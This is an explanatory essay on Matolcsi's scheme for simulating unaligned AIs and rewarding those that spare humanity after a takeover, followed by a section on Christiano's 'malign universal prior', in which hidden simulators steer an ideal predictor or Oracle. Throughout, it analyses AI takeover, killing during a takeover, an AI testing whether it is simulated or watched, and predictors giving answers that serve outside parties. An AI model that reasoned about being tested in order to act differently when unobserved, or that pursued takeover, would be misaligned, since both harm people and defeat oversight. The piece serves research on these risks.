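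The AI has to bind itself in this way before it becomes much more intelligent. Soares's signs of reality would be harder to use against simulators with galaxies of computers and superintelligent help than against today's developers. But as the AI spread through space, it would become more confident that it was in base reality, because simulators would be less and less likely to simulate so large a world. If it had only postponed killing people, it could kill them then. Matolcsi therefore counts it as a failure if the AI starts testing whether it is simulated before it has bound itself. An AI that chose by policy evaluation would keep to the rule without being bound, but there is no guarantee that the first AI to take over would reason that way.

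Let p be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations. If it is, sparing people gains it ten planets. If it is in base reality, sparing them costs it one. If it values planets in proportion to their number, it should spare people when

10p > 1 − p

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. An AI in the nested test worlds might need to be more than 99.99% confident that it was still being tested, because behaving well would cost it control of the world. Matolcsi's AI can still take everything except the Earth.

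He also offers partial rewards. The reward shrinks in proportion to the number of people the AI kills, but he would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some people alive and free. He would give the same to one that felt it had to kill everyone but first scanned their brains and ran the scans in a virtual world, provided the simulated people were conscious. An AI that improved life on Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't mind could earn ten more planets.

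### What the number of simulations does

The AI would not know that any of this was going to happen. Suppose that humanity succeeds with probability q, and then runs N simulations and pays r planets to each AI that spares people. Otherwise a single unaligned AI takes over base reality, where sparing people costs it c planets. An AI that evaluates policies compares what it would gain in all the simulations with what it would lose in base reality. It should spare people if

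qNr > (1 − q)c

N and r appear only as a product, so only the total reward matters. A thousand simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth the same to this AI as one with a reward of 10,000.

An AI that uses SIA and considers only what its own choice causes reaches the same inequality. It gives being simulated a weight of qN and being real a weight of 1 − q, then multiplies the first by r and the second by c and compares the products.

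SSA can give a different answer. Suppose the reference class contains only AIs that have just taken over a world, and that no possible world contains both real and simulated ones. If humanity succeeds, every member of the class is simulated, whether there is one or a million of them. The AI's credence that it is simulated is then just q, and it should spare people only if

qr > (1 − q)c

The table uses a 1% chance of success, 1,000 simulations, a reward of ten planets and a cost of one.

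| How the AI reasons | Credence in being simulated | Expected gain from sparing people | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | not needed | 100 planets | 0.99 | spare |
| SIA, own choice only | 91% | 9.1 | 0.09 | spare |
| SSA, own choice only | 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 | don't spare |
| SSA, all copies choose alike | 1% | 100 | 0.99 | spare |

The third row depends on both assumptions about the reference class. If the universe is large enough to contain many civilisations, of which 1% succeed, real and simulated AIs both exist, and SSA also gives 91%. SSA gives about the same answer if the reference class includes ten million other observers whether humanity succeeds or fails, because a thousand more AIs then hardly change the size of the class.

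Matolcsi would rather give many small rewards than a few large ones. He suspects that the first AI to take over may not carefully maximise expected value, and that a high chance of being simulated would sway it more than a small chance of a huge reward. But adding simulations doesn't change the credence of the AI in the third row. Dividing the same 10,000 planets differently would change its choice.

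| Simulations | Planets for each | Credence under SIA | Credence under SSA | Does the SSA user in the third row spare people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 1% | no |
| 1,000 | 10 | 91% | 1% | no |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 1% | yes, barely |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 1% | yes |

The other three kinds of AI spare people in every row. So if simulators could not predict which rule an AI would use, they would do better to run fewer simulations and offer larger rewards than Matolcsi suggests.

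### A bargain between worlds

Matolcsi thinks his scheme amounts to acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Humans who succeed give planets to AIs that failed to take over, and AIs that take over leave a planet to humans who failed, but neither side receives anything from the party it gives to.

If the humans and the AI can predict each other well, nobody needs to run the simulations. The successful humans could work out what an unaligned AI would have done and build what it wanted. Soares argued that the number of simulations was therefore irrelevant to an AI that cares about the outside world, and the policy inequality implies the same. Matolcsi still includes simulations in the proposal to account for AIs that reason causally, and because accurate prediction may require simulation.

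Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that an AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be able to predict a distant civilisation. The civilisation would know this, and would have no reason to reward a decision that the reward could not have influenced. An AI at that stage might still respond to a simple argument that it could be in a simulation, or to a clear promise it had read.

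If humans have a 1% chance of success, the trade requires them to give up at least 99 planets in the worlds they win to save one in the worlds they lose. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants only to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, but he favours it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. Soares suspected that the winners would find better uses for their planets. Matolcsi answered that even a small minority of the winners could supply enough planets for the trade.

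### Why clever reasoning does not make an AI generous

Soares argued in 2022 that an AI that uses policy evaluation and wants paperclips cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips. In a one-off exchange with a rock that has "cooperate" painted on it, the AI cheats, because the rock will do the same thing either way. Soares thought people expect too much from such agents because they hear that the agents cooperate with one another and imagine that one would leave humanity a few stars out of goodwill.

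People can easily end up in the position of the rock. A keeper might think there is a 50% chance that his boxed AI would hand over half the universe if he released it. He would then expect a quarter of the universe, which may seem better than waiting for somebody else's AI to kill everyone. But he would also release an AI that looked the same to him and planned to keep everything, so the AI has nothing to gain by being honest. The deal would work only if he understood the AI's mind well enough to know what it would do later. Soares thinks anyone who could do that could build an aligned AI instead.

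Matolcsi's simulators avoid this problem because they reward the AI only after they have seen what it does. Soares doubted that people could tell an AI precisely enough what to build with their half of the universe, but Matolcsi asks for less, mainly that it leave people alone. He compares guessing the simulators' wishes to predicting which answers will earn a reward in training, which an AI would already be good at.

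Soares also criticized versions of the simulation plan in which humans offer the AI its own property. Suppose they ask it for half the universe and promise to use part of that half to simulate it and reward it for its generosity. If the AI refuses, it keeps the whole universe and knows that the simulations will never exist. If it agrees, it keeps half and gets back perhaps another hundredth, for a total of 0.51 of the universe, so it does better by refusing. Matolcsi agrees, but in his scheme the reward comes from worlds where humanity won without the AI's help, so it adds to what the AI could have had.

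### Rewards and threats

Soares also rejected a version in which the AI cares only about its own sensations and humans promise to give its simulated copies bad sensations unless it cooperates. He calls this a threat and expects the AI to ignore it, for the same reason that a human keeper should refuse to release an AI that threatens copies of him.

One critic suggested that a rogue AI could get around Nelson's original promise to turn it off by changing itself to disregard such promises before it looked at the outside world. When Nelson simulated it, he would find that it had already made itself impossible to deter, and he would have no reason to go on.

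It is harder to call Matolcsi's offer a threat. The simulators would not create the simulated AIs at all if they had no hope of influencing real ones, so an AI that wants paperclips loses nothing if they create it and then decline to give it planets. But another AI might want its experiences to be as good as possible on average over all its copies. If it refuses the offer, a thousand copies confined to small computers will lower that average, so for this AI, creating them is a threat. Matolcsi tries to ensure that every simulated AI gains something by existing, partly so that no AI has grounds to treat the offer as blackmail, but that may not satisfy an AI that cares about the average.

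### Simulators who want something else

The AI has no obvious reason to assume that its simulators like humans. Soares asks why they might not reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that an AI should ask who would be interested in Earth at the time when people first built advanced AI. The descendants of those people seem an obvious answer. The simulators might instead be descendants of an AI that won, but he thinks a successful humanity would have at least as good a reason to run the simulations.

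Matolcsi's proposal works only if simulators who reward mercy are more common or more generous than those who would punish it. The proposal is itself evidence that some people would want to carry it out, and the AI may have read it.

Other successful species could complicate the bargain. One commenter imagined that the ancient relatives of crocodiles once had a 20% chance of producing an aligned AI, compared with 0.01% for humans. If the crocodile relatives had more worlds to trade with than humans did, an AI might care more about their wishes than ours. But their wishes wouldn't necessarily include killing humans, so the AI might be able to satisfy both.

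Turchin offers another reason for an uncertain AI to choose mercy. If it spares people, it can still kill them later, but killing them is irreversible. This is only a reason to wait, so it would protect people only until the AI felt sure of its situation. Matolcsi's scheme, by contrast, needs the AI to permanently give up the option of killing people while it is still unsure.

### How likely humanity must be to succeed

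The required reward rises as humanity's chance of success, q, falls. Rearranging the policy inequality shows that the winners must hand over more than (1 − q)/q planets for each planet the AI gives up by sparing people.

| Chance that humanity succeeds | Total payment needed for each planet |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 planet |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 1% | more than 99 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million |
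| 2⁻⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²² |

Soares suggested that the last row might be close to the truth. He was thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world keeps splitting into branches where different chance events happen. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance of success because she doesn't know how hard it is to align an AI. If it is far too hard for us, nearly every branch fails, and her 20% reflects only her ignorance. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds. Even if the people in that branch gave up everything they had, they could hardly obtain a single star for the people in the other branches.

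Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that the share of successful branches can't be so small if individual people can make a useful difference, because quantum chance decades ago affected who was born. If one good researcher lowers the risk of a takeover by even one part in ten billion, chance must matter trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵ implies. Soares agreed that chance matters more the earlier the branches divide. His figure was for people already facing an AI takeover who wanted rescue by branches that had only just separated from theirs.

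It therefore matters who would reward the AI. People whose branch divided from ours very recently would care about us most, but nearly all of them would be dead too. Civilisations that diverged long ago are more likely to have survived, but they have many other failed worlds to consider. Matolcsi's argument requires only that the rescuers resemble us closely enough for our making such plans to be evidence that they made them too, even if they are not versions of us.

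Greenblatt compared the arrangement to insurance among many civilisations that all expect, on the evidence they have so far, to face about the same danger. They would agree that any survivors will compensate the AIs that defeated the others. If one in a thousand survives, each survivor would have to compensate the AIs from 999 failed civilisations, which a civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily do.

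Soares objected that the civilisations might nearly all fail together, since they would be attempting the same problem with similar abilities. He added that more competent civilisations would see they were getting a poor deal, and compared the arrangement to sharing cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that people would want to join at ten, before anyone knew who would smoke.

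That disagreement is about what an updateless agent should ignore. An AI that has worked out that humans never had a chance will set q close to zero if it uses everything it knows. If it instead follows the rule it would have chosen before working that out, it will keep q at whatever value seemed reasonable then. The example with a 1% chance can therefore still work even after a proof that our world was doomed, but only if the AI and whoever is supposed to reward it both ignore the proof, and nobody has a full theory of when they should.

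### Paying an AI nobody can identify

Successful humans wouldn't know exactly which AI had killed everyone in the other worlds. It might have wanted paperclips, gold obelisks or something no human had thought of. Soares argued that these humans would have to divide their rewards among so many possible AIs that hardly anything would reach the right one.

Matolcsi answered that having many possible kinds of AI lowers each kind's chance of being the real winner by the same factor as its chance of being simulated. Suppose there are 100 equally likely kinds of AI, and humans, if they succeed, simulate ten of each. If q is the probability that humans succeed and N is the total number of simulations (here 1,000), a paperclip AI has a weight of qN/100 for being simulated and (1 − q)/100 for being real. The factor of 1/100 cancels, so its odds of being simulated are the same as if there were only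 one kind of AI.

While the two men were discussing terms for a $100 bet on the point, Matolcsi persuaded Soares that the scheme could survive this objection if the simulations were convincing and their mix of AIs didn't differ from reality in a way an AI could predict. Soares also accepted that the survivors could use real cases. They could look for alien species in their own region that were about to build an unaligned AI, then make the AI an offer without revealing themselves until it had chosen.

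Matolcsi had other ideas for making an AI less sure that its makers were doomed. The simulators could make some simulated societies less competent than ours, so that an AI with incompetent makers might still expect competent simulators. They could simulate smaller universes, so that the AI would suspect the universe outside was much larger. They could also tamper with its estimate of humanity's chances, though he was unsure whether that would be ethical.

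### Rival simulations

The researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an unaligned AI could run simulations too. After taking over, it might simulate its own early life so many times that its younger self would expect to be in one of these simulations rather than one run by humans. If the AI wins much more often than humanity, it has more computers for running them.

The AI could not weaken humanity's offer merely by running rival simulations. Suppose it later simulates itself M times and gives the copies nothing, whatever they do. The copies' choices then bring no gain or loss, so neither the policy inequality nor the calculation under SIA depends on M. Under SSA, the simulations would make sparing people more attractive, because the worlds where the AI wins would now have M + 1 AIs in the reference class, only one of which would lose a real planet by sparing people. With a 1% chance of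 human success and a reward of ten planets, nine rival simulations would be enough to make sparing people the better choice.

To counter the human offer, the AI would have to reward its copies for refusing to spare people. But rewarding another paperclip AI with paperclips only moves them from one place to another, so the policy of refusing gains nothing overall. An AI that reasons causally has even less reason to give the reward, because by the time it has the resources, its younger self has already chosen. Matolcsi adds that humans would give up far more than a planet's worth of resources to save the Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets alike would give up no more than one planet's worth to take it.

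The objection is stronger for AIs that want something limited, such as staying alive or protecting their reward signal. Matolcsi hoped to ask these AIs for more than a planet. If a simulated AI of this kind created a successor aligned with humanity and handed over power, the simulators would guarantee its survival. If it only left people alone, they would give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed people needlessly, at most 25%. But an AI that had conquered the universe could match the guarantee of survival by using a small share of its resources to keep a huge number of copies of itself alive.

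Greenblatt also expected other civilisations to make similar offers, and this competition would raise the reward each had to offer until none gained much from the deal. Matolcsi conceded that this made the larger demand less likely to succeed. Such an AI might still leave the Earth alone, because it would give up very little by doing so.

### Whether anyone can promise this now

Matolcsi said in his post that if he lived to see humanity succeed, he would spend much of his share on the simulations. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, advised against committing to the scheme. He thought people should promise only to consider the argument carefully later, because acausal trade might expose them to dangers they don't yet understand. Matolcsi came to agree that nobody should promise specific actions until people know how to deal with blackmail between worlds.

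Wei Dai doubted that a commitment was possible, since nothing people do today would bind them after they had built a superintelligence. Matolcsi also worried that, a million years after the danger had passed, he might feel that ten planets were too much to give up for people he had never met. He wanted his present fear to count, and suggested that a child who solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his adult wealth on action figures would probably keep the promise. Dai saw no reason why the adult should. He added that money matters less to people as they get richer, but someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible can always use another planet.

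Humans can make up for doubt about their promise by offering a larger reward. If successful humans will keep the promise with probability f, the expected reward falls from qNr to fqNr, so at f = 50% they need to offer only twice as much. A binding commitment isn't necessary, as long as the AI thinks there is a fair chance that someone will reward it. It would be a more serious problem if the people most likely to succeed were also the least likely to give the reward, for instance because they had all come to agree that there were better uses for the planets.

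### The price of a delay

To spare people, an AI may have to give up much more than a single planet. An AI that cared nothing for them might turn the whole Earth into factories and launch probes into space as soon as possible. If it had to keep the planet habitable, it would launch them later, and the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach in the meantime.

Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If expanding alien civilisations are also claiming territory, he puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. He thinks the AI might not lose a whole year, because it could build its factories on Mars and would need time anyway to make sure its successors kept its goals before sending them to distant galaxies.

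If the AI did lose a year, ten planets would be far too small a reward. On Ord's figure, if humanity had a 1% chance of success, the humans who succeeded would have to give the AI about one fifty-millionth of their universe. If the chance were one in ten billion, they would have to give about twice everything they owned. The scheme can therefore work despite quite poor odds of human success or a year's delay, but not despite every combination of the two.

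Greenblatt said that Matolcsi's exact offer would probably not work because the amount was wrong. He guessed that about one ten-millionth of humanity's resources in total would give decent results. At a 1% chance of success, that is worth about five times as much to the AI as avoiding a year's delay, by Ord's estimate. By Greenblatt's rough calculation, if evolved life in general ends up controlling 1% of all resources and spends a millonth of its share on saving failed civilisations, one hundred-millionth of all resources would be available, just enough to make up for the delay on Matolcsi's higher estimate.

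These figures leave out the risk to the AI. One commenter argued that people left alive and free might build a rival AI or find another way to fight back. The approved behaviour allows the AI to prevent that, but an AI that had barely won might not want to take the chance.

### Deaths during the takeover

The reward would do little to restrain an AI while it was fighting for control. If it killed a tenth of humanity, it would lose one planet out of ten in a simulation. But if the attack made it slightly more likely to be the first AI to win the universe, the gain in base reality could be vastly larger. Matolcsi expects the AI to avoid pointless killing, but he says the reward would not stop it from using nuclear weapons against a country that stood in its way.

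The nested test worlds failed for the same reason. An AI that is unsure whether it is simulated can be persuaded to give up something small, such as the Earth once it has won, but not easily to accept a greater risk of losing. Matolcsi agrees with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

The AI also might not take the argument seriously. Matolcsi notes that some people who are very shrewd about politics would never give up a real planet because of hypothetical simulators. He thinks an AI like that would probably fail to take over the world, but he can't rule out that it would succeed.

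### Duties to the simulated

Running the simulations could create a great deal of suffering. Unless every simulated AI spares people, some simulated humans will experience their own extermination. Someone who came across Nelson's proposal to simulate every possible unfriendly AI said it sounded like the worst policy a civilisation could choose.

Matolcsi's rule is that everyone the simulators create should eventually be glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated humans and animals to have no experiences, or to be played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If an AI could detect that, the simulators would have to use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for what they had suffered. He admits that not everyone thinks suffering can be made up for.

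The simulators couldn't avoid the problem by making the AI itself unconscious. If they never simulated conscious AIs, a conscious one would know it was in base reality and could do as it liked. The simulators would therefore have duties even to an AI that had tried to kill everyone, which is partly why Matolcsi would give it a computer to run on.

The rule against creating miserable AIs leaves a gap in the protection. An AI that finds its life miserable and can't be consoled with anything less than the whole universe might reason that kind simulators would never have created it, conclude that it is real and kill everyone. Matolcsi would accept this risk to avoid creating such AIs, which he thinks are unlikely to arise anyway.

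Some AIs might also want things that nobody should give them, and he would try to negotiate a substitute. An AI that loved fox-hunting, for example, might get 30 planets instead of ten if it hunted only robot foxes that couldn't feel anything. There may be no acceptable bargain with some other AIs, and those would have no reason to spare anyone. Trading on predictions, as Greenblatt suggests, would avoid most of the harm to simulated beings, as long as the predictions were not detailed enough to be conscious themselves.

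### What the bargain would buy

If the scheme worked, people who lost control to an unaligned AI would keep the Earth and their freedom on it, and the AI would own nearly everything else. Matolcsi still considers that a tragedy. He presents the scheme as a reason to doubt that an AI takeover has more than an 80% chance of killing literally everyone, but he does not think it makes building such an AI acceptable.

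Soares thinks that if anything survives, it is more likely to be a recording. An AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans. The aliens might revive the people in comfort or use the scans for some less pleasant purpose. He would still say the AI had killed everyone.

Other critics asked why successful humans should trade with AIs when they could instead simulate people who were about to die and bring them out of the simulation alive. That would satisfy someone who only wants people like the victims to go on living somewhere, but it would not help the original people in base reality, whom Matolcsi wants to save.

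The bargain also depends on somebody, somewhere, succeeding at alignment. If humanity's chance of success rises from 1% to 2%, the minimum reward for sparing one planet falls from 99 planets to 49, so ordinary alignment work reduces both the reward humanity must offer and the chance that it will need the bargain. A nuclear war or a pandemic that ended civilisation would leave no AI to accept the offer. One argument based on Nelson's proposal is therefore that, if humanity can't have an aligned AI, an unaligned one is much better than extinction without any AI. That conclusion is only as strong as the case for expecting the AI to take the deal, and it doesn't account for what the AI might do to other inhabited worlds after sparing ours.

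## A predictor that concludes its data come from simulators

Matolcsi's offer of ten planets is meant for an AI with goals and would not sway one built only to predict. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that even an ideal predictor could give answers that served somebody else. It might conclude that its data probably come from a simulation, then predict whatever the simulators would show it next. This would weaken the case that a predictor is safer because people can decide for themselves what to do with its answers. His argument concerns an idealised reasoner that nobody could build, and people disagree about whether anything similar could happen in a real system.

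### Weighing every program

The ideal predictor uses Solomonoff induction, which Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* traces to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. Its data, such as the output of a camera, are stored as a string of 0s and 1s. The predictor considers every program that could run on some fixed computer and gives each a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. This is the chance that L tosses of a fair coin would spell out that program. The predictor discards every program that fails to reproduce the data so far, then predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' outputs.

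The starting weights make up the universal prior. Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 100 bits long and outputs 1 as the next bit, while the other is 110 bits long and outputs 0. The shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor assigns 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the next bit is 0, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the longer one determines all later predictions.

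No real computer can do this. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a long time will ever produce more output. The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

The predictor requires an impossible computation, but if the correct program is K bits long, it will give the true next bit a probability below 50% at most K times, however long it runs. Each time it makes this mistake, programs with more than half of the remaining weight are wrong and drop out. With a suitable way of writing programs, the total weight starts at no more than 1. It can never fall below 2⁻ᴷ, the weight of the correct program, so it can't be halved more than K times. But K could be in the thousands for a program that describes a universe, and one mistake might be enough to cause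 a disaster.

### Life inside a short program

Solomonoff induction penalises long programs but not slow ones. A program that simulates the whole universe from its beginning may therefore outweigh one that simulates only the Earth, because the early universe may be simpler to describe. Other short programs simulate universes quite different from ours. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), which restates Christiano's argument, describes what might happen in some of them.

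1. A short program sets out the laws and starting state of a simple universe and runs it for a very long time. Intelligent life evolves there and spreads.
2. The inhabitants work out their physics and realise how short a program for their universe would be. Predictors elsewhere that use the universal prior will give such programs a lot of weight.
3. Each program also needs a rule for reading its output from the universe, for instance by sampling one location at regular intervals. The inhabitants take control of the places that would be simplest to read from.
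4. They simulate other universes to find people who are about to base an important decision on such a predictor. They then write out the data that the predictor will receive.
5. Their output stays accurate until the decision, so the program keeps its weight. Then they write something false that leads the people to choose what the inhabitants want.

As an example of an output rule, Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could change the program's predictions by moving iron. This rule is too complicated to have much weight, but the inhabitants of a simpler universe might find much simpler rules.

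*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the kind of decision that simulators might target. In its example, a person will think in a sealed room for a year and then report a conclusion, and other people use the predictor to learn that conclusion in advance. These people cannot check the prediction before acting on it, so the simulators could supply a conclusion of their own. The most valuable decision for the simulators to influence might be which program to write and run next, because they could persuade people to build a copy of them.

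In Christiano's argument, a program that predicts well and then starts making false predictions need not be longer than one that simply predicts well. It would have to be longer if somebody had written the change of behaviour into it, but here the program only has to describe a universe in which the inhabitants evolve, and they think of the plan themselves.

### Which explanation is shorter

The simulator explanation competes with the direct one, a program that simulates our universe and reads the data from the real camera. Let D be the program's length in bits. The program must describe the laws and starting state of our universe, find one camera in it, and specify how that camera encodes its input.

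A program that goes through simulators needs S bits to describe their universe and its output rule. The simulators must then single out the same camera from everything else they could imitate. If they imitated each source of data in proportion to its weight in the universal prior, this would cost another D bits, and the direct program would always win. But they can ignore sources that no important decision depends on. Suppose the sources they care about make up one part in 2ᴬ of the prior. They can then give each of these 2ᴬ times its usual share, which saves A bits. The effective length of their explanation is

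S + D − A

which is less than D only if A is greater than S.

Xu estimates S using Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to simple rules. Enthusiasts have written the game in as little as 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for an 8-by-8 starting pattern and 2 for the output rule, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He is guessing that a pattern this small could lead to intelligent life, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The table uses 128 bits for S and an invented figure of 1,000 bits for D.

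| Bits saved by ignoring other data (A) | Effective length through simulators | Which explanation has more weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,088 | the direct one, by about 3 × 10²⁶ to 1 |
| 118 | 1,010 | the direct one, by 1,024 to 1 |
| 138 | 990 | the simulators, by 1,024 to 1 |
| 300 | 828 | the simulators, by about 6 × 10⁵¹ to 1 |

A change of 20 bits takes the predictor from near certainty that its data are real to near certainty that they are simulated, and nobody can estimate A or S anywhere near that precisely.

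Xu suggests that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given group of simulators, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these two factors save only 30 to 40 bits, far short of the 128 needed. He also guesses that the predictor's data would contain at least a million bytes of information about its situation. If the simulators saved even a small part of that, they would win easily. But a short program can produce a very long record, so the record's length is weak evidence of how much they save.

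In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains where the rest of the saving in bits might come from. As far as the ideal predictor can tell at the outset, its data could as easily have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as from a camera on an inhabited planet. The direct program needs extra bits to rule out places like stars, but the simulators' program doesn't, because the simulators have no interest in influencing them. Wyeth can't say whether this saves enough bits, but he finds no obvious flaw in the logic.

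He had previously thought that if an ideal predictor took simulators seriously, people should too, so there was no attack to worry about. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor, doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. A person knows that anyone who makes predictions about the world must be a thinking being in it, so she isn't surprised to see it through a pair of eyes. Solomonoff induction lacks that background knowledge, so it needs some other explanation for why its data come from a camera, and the hypothesis that simulators produce the data would provide one.

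Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, tells a story about this surprise in a review of Xu's post. Wizards summon a highly intelligent being, whom they call the Holy One, to save their world. She soon masters the world's laws but wonders why she is the Holy One and not a milkmaid. She works out what civilisations in other simple universes would want to simulate, and concludes that they would simulate her, because she is about to decide something important. So she does what those civilisations want instead of helping the wizards. A milkmaid in the same world would have much less reason to think she was simulated.

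### An Oracle without the universal prior

Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is a distraction. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with aliens. People ask the Oracle how likely it is that their president will, ten years from now, approve of the outcome if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

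Ordinary evidence favours war. But the Oracle reasons that simulating only an Oracle and its observations at a moment like this would take little compute, so there may be millions of such simulations for every real case. Their makers would run them to influence real Oracles. The Oracle also concludes that most civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. So in a simulation, it should expect to see the president approve if people give in and disapprove if they fight.

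Suppose that in base reality the president has a 90% chance of approving of a war and a 20% chance of approving of a concession. In the simulations, the chances are 0% for the war and 100% for the concession.

| Oracle's credence that it is simulated | Approval after war | Approval after giving in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 20% |
| 10% | 81% | 28% |
| 50% | 45% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 99.2% |

The recommendation changes once the Oracle's credence that it is simulated rises above about 41%. An Oracle that is unsure whether such simulators exist may not reach that threshold under SSA, though under SIA the number that might exist would count heavily. If a farmer objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an Oracle, the Oracle accepts that this would be a good argument from a real farmer, but it doesn't believe he exists.

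Matolcsi's simulators gain influence by running many simulations, whereas Christiano's gain it by being simple to describe. Running many copies can also help under the universal prior, because it makes a copy easier to pick out. For example, suppose a program could read data from any of 2⁷⁰ places in the simulators' universe, so that specifying one place takes 70 bits. If the simulators put the same simulation in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) of those places, the programs that read from one of the copies together have as much weight as a single program with a 30-bit address.

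According to Matolcsi, the Oracle's mistake is mainly that it answers a question about probability when people care about consequences. The decision can affect very little in a short simulation, but in base reality the future of many planets depends on it. Suppose the Oracle is 99% confident that it is simulated, but the decision matters a million times as much if it is not. Weighted by importance, base reality counts for 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, and the simulations count for 0.99, so war would still be the better choice.

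To use such weights, the Oracle needs to know what matters to people, which a pure predictor was not supposed to need. People could instead ask it to assume that it is in base reality. With Solomonoff induction, they would have to find a way to tell which programs contain simulators, because the programs are not labeled.

### Whether simulators could carry it out

The ideal predictor can run every program for any length of time, but simulators inside one of those programs have limited computing power. In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist objects that the simulators would need to understand the universal prior well enough to control its predictions while lacking the power to use it themselves. It isn't clear that they could be in that position. One reply in the same discussion is that algorithms for the same problem often differ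 greatly in efficiency, so simulators could predict the data by a more efficient method than the predictor uses. That seems right for a predictor that works by brute force, but it is less convincing for one that already uses the best available methods.

Xu adds that simulators could spread the effort over many targets, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. The simulators would also have to want influence over other universes enough to devote the resources to it. Wyeth doubts they would, because he suspects that caring about what happens in every mathematically possible universe is a philosophical mistake. He adds that life would have to evolve fairly quickly in the simulators' universe, since a program may need many bits to specify a very late time.

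The simulators also can't see which part of their universe a program reads, and they never find out whether an attempt has worked. They might try many likely places at once, but by the time they evolve, the program may already have output a great deal of data they didn't control. Xu replies that the direct program has the same difficulty, because it must skip billions of years of history before it reaches the camera. Both programs can specify when to start reading with a large round number, which takes few bits to write.

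Rival simulators' efforts might cancel out, and if they expected this, they would have no reason to try. Xu thinks that one group would usually dominate, since a universe only ten bits simpler than its rival gets 1,024 times the weight. A hundred equally simple groups could each act with 1% probability, or they could make an acausal trade and push in an agreed direction. Matolcsi points out that they would all gain if people handed power to an AI that served the average simulator.

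Even if the simulators' influences cancelled out, that wouldn't restore the right answer. If simulators hold nearly all the weight and half of them push each way, the predictor gives each answer a probability of about 50%, even if the direct program gives one of them nearly 100%. The predictor would not be systematically biased towards some alien goal, but it would be useless.

### Correcting the predictor with data

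In another review of Xu's post, the researcher John Wentworth objects that enough data should remove the problem. In any world that a program could generate, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as the best program. Simulators who keep making false predictions lose their weight, so they can't have lasting influence.

Wentworth notes that the guarantee doesn't cover worlds that contain an ideal predictor and respond to its predictions, because the ideal predictor can't itself run as a program. Those are the worlds that simulators would care about. He regards this as a more general difficulty with reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, and he expects a good solution to deal with the simulators as well.

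Christiano replied that simulators could predict accurately everything people can check and lie only about important decisions where feedback comes too late or never. Earlier data would give the predictor no reason to doubt the simulators. Wentworth answered that people could train the predictor on similar decisions if they could tell which answers were right, but they may not know in advance which decisions the simulators will lie about.

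Wyeth agrees that the predictor should give the simulator hypothesis less weight over time. If simulators intervene after important moments, each such moment that passes without an intervention is evidence against the hypothesis. But this could take many years. Wei Dai pointed out that simulators could stop a simulation after intervening and use the computing power to start another from a world in which they had not yet intervened. The predictor would then keep finding itself in a history that such simulations share.

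An AI that acts on its predictions may learn even more slowly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses actions using a universal prior. It finds that some versions of the prior make AIXI misbehave drastically, even without simulators, because AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct the prior's bias. With one such prior and a finite lifetime, AIXI regards every action as equally good.

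### From the ideal predictor to a trained system

Xu, Matolcsi and Wyeth support the argument with reasoning and thought experiments, and none reports seeing this behaviour in a trained system. The language models that mistake real companies for parts of a test suspect human testers rather than inhabitants of another universe.

Kosoy thinks the danger could nevertheless affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses about its own observations instead of the world as a whole, and can work out which civilisations would want to simulate it. Developers who plan to keep making an AI more capable can't rely on it lacking that last ability. Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks, whose training also favours some explanations over others.

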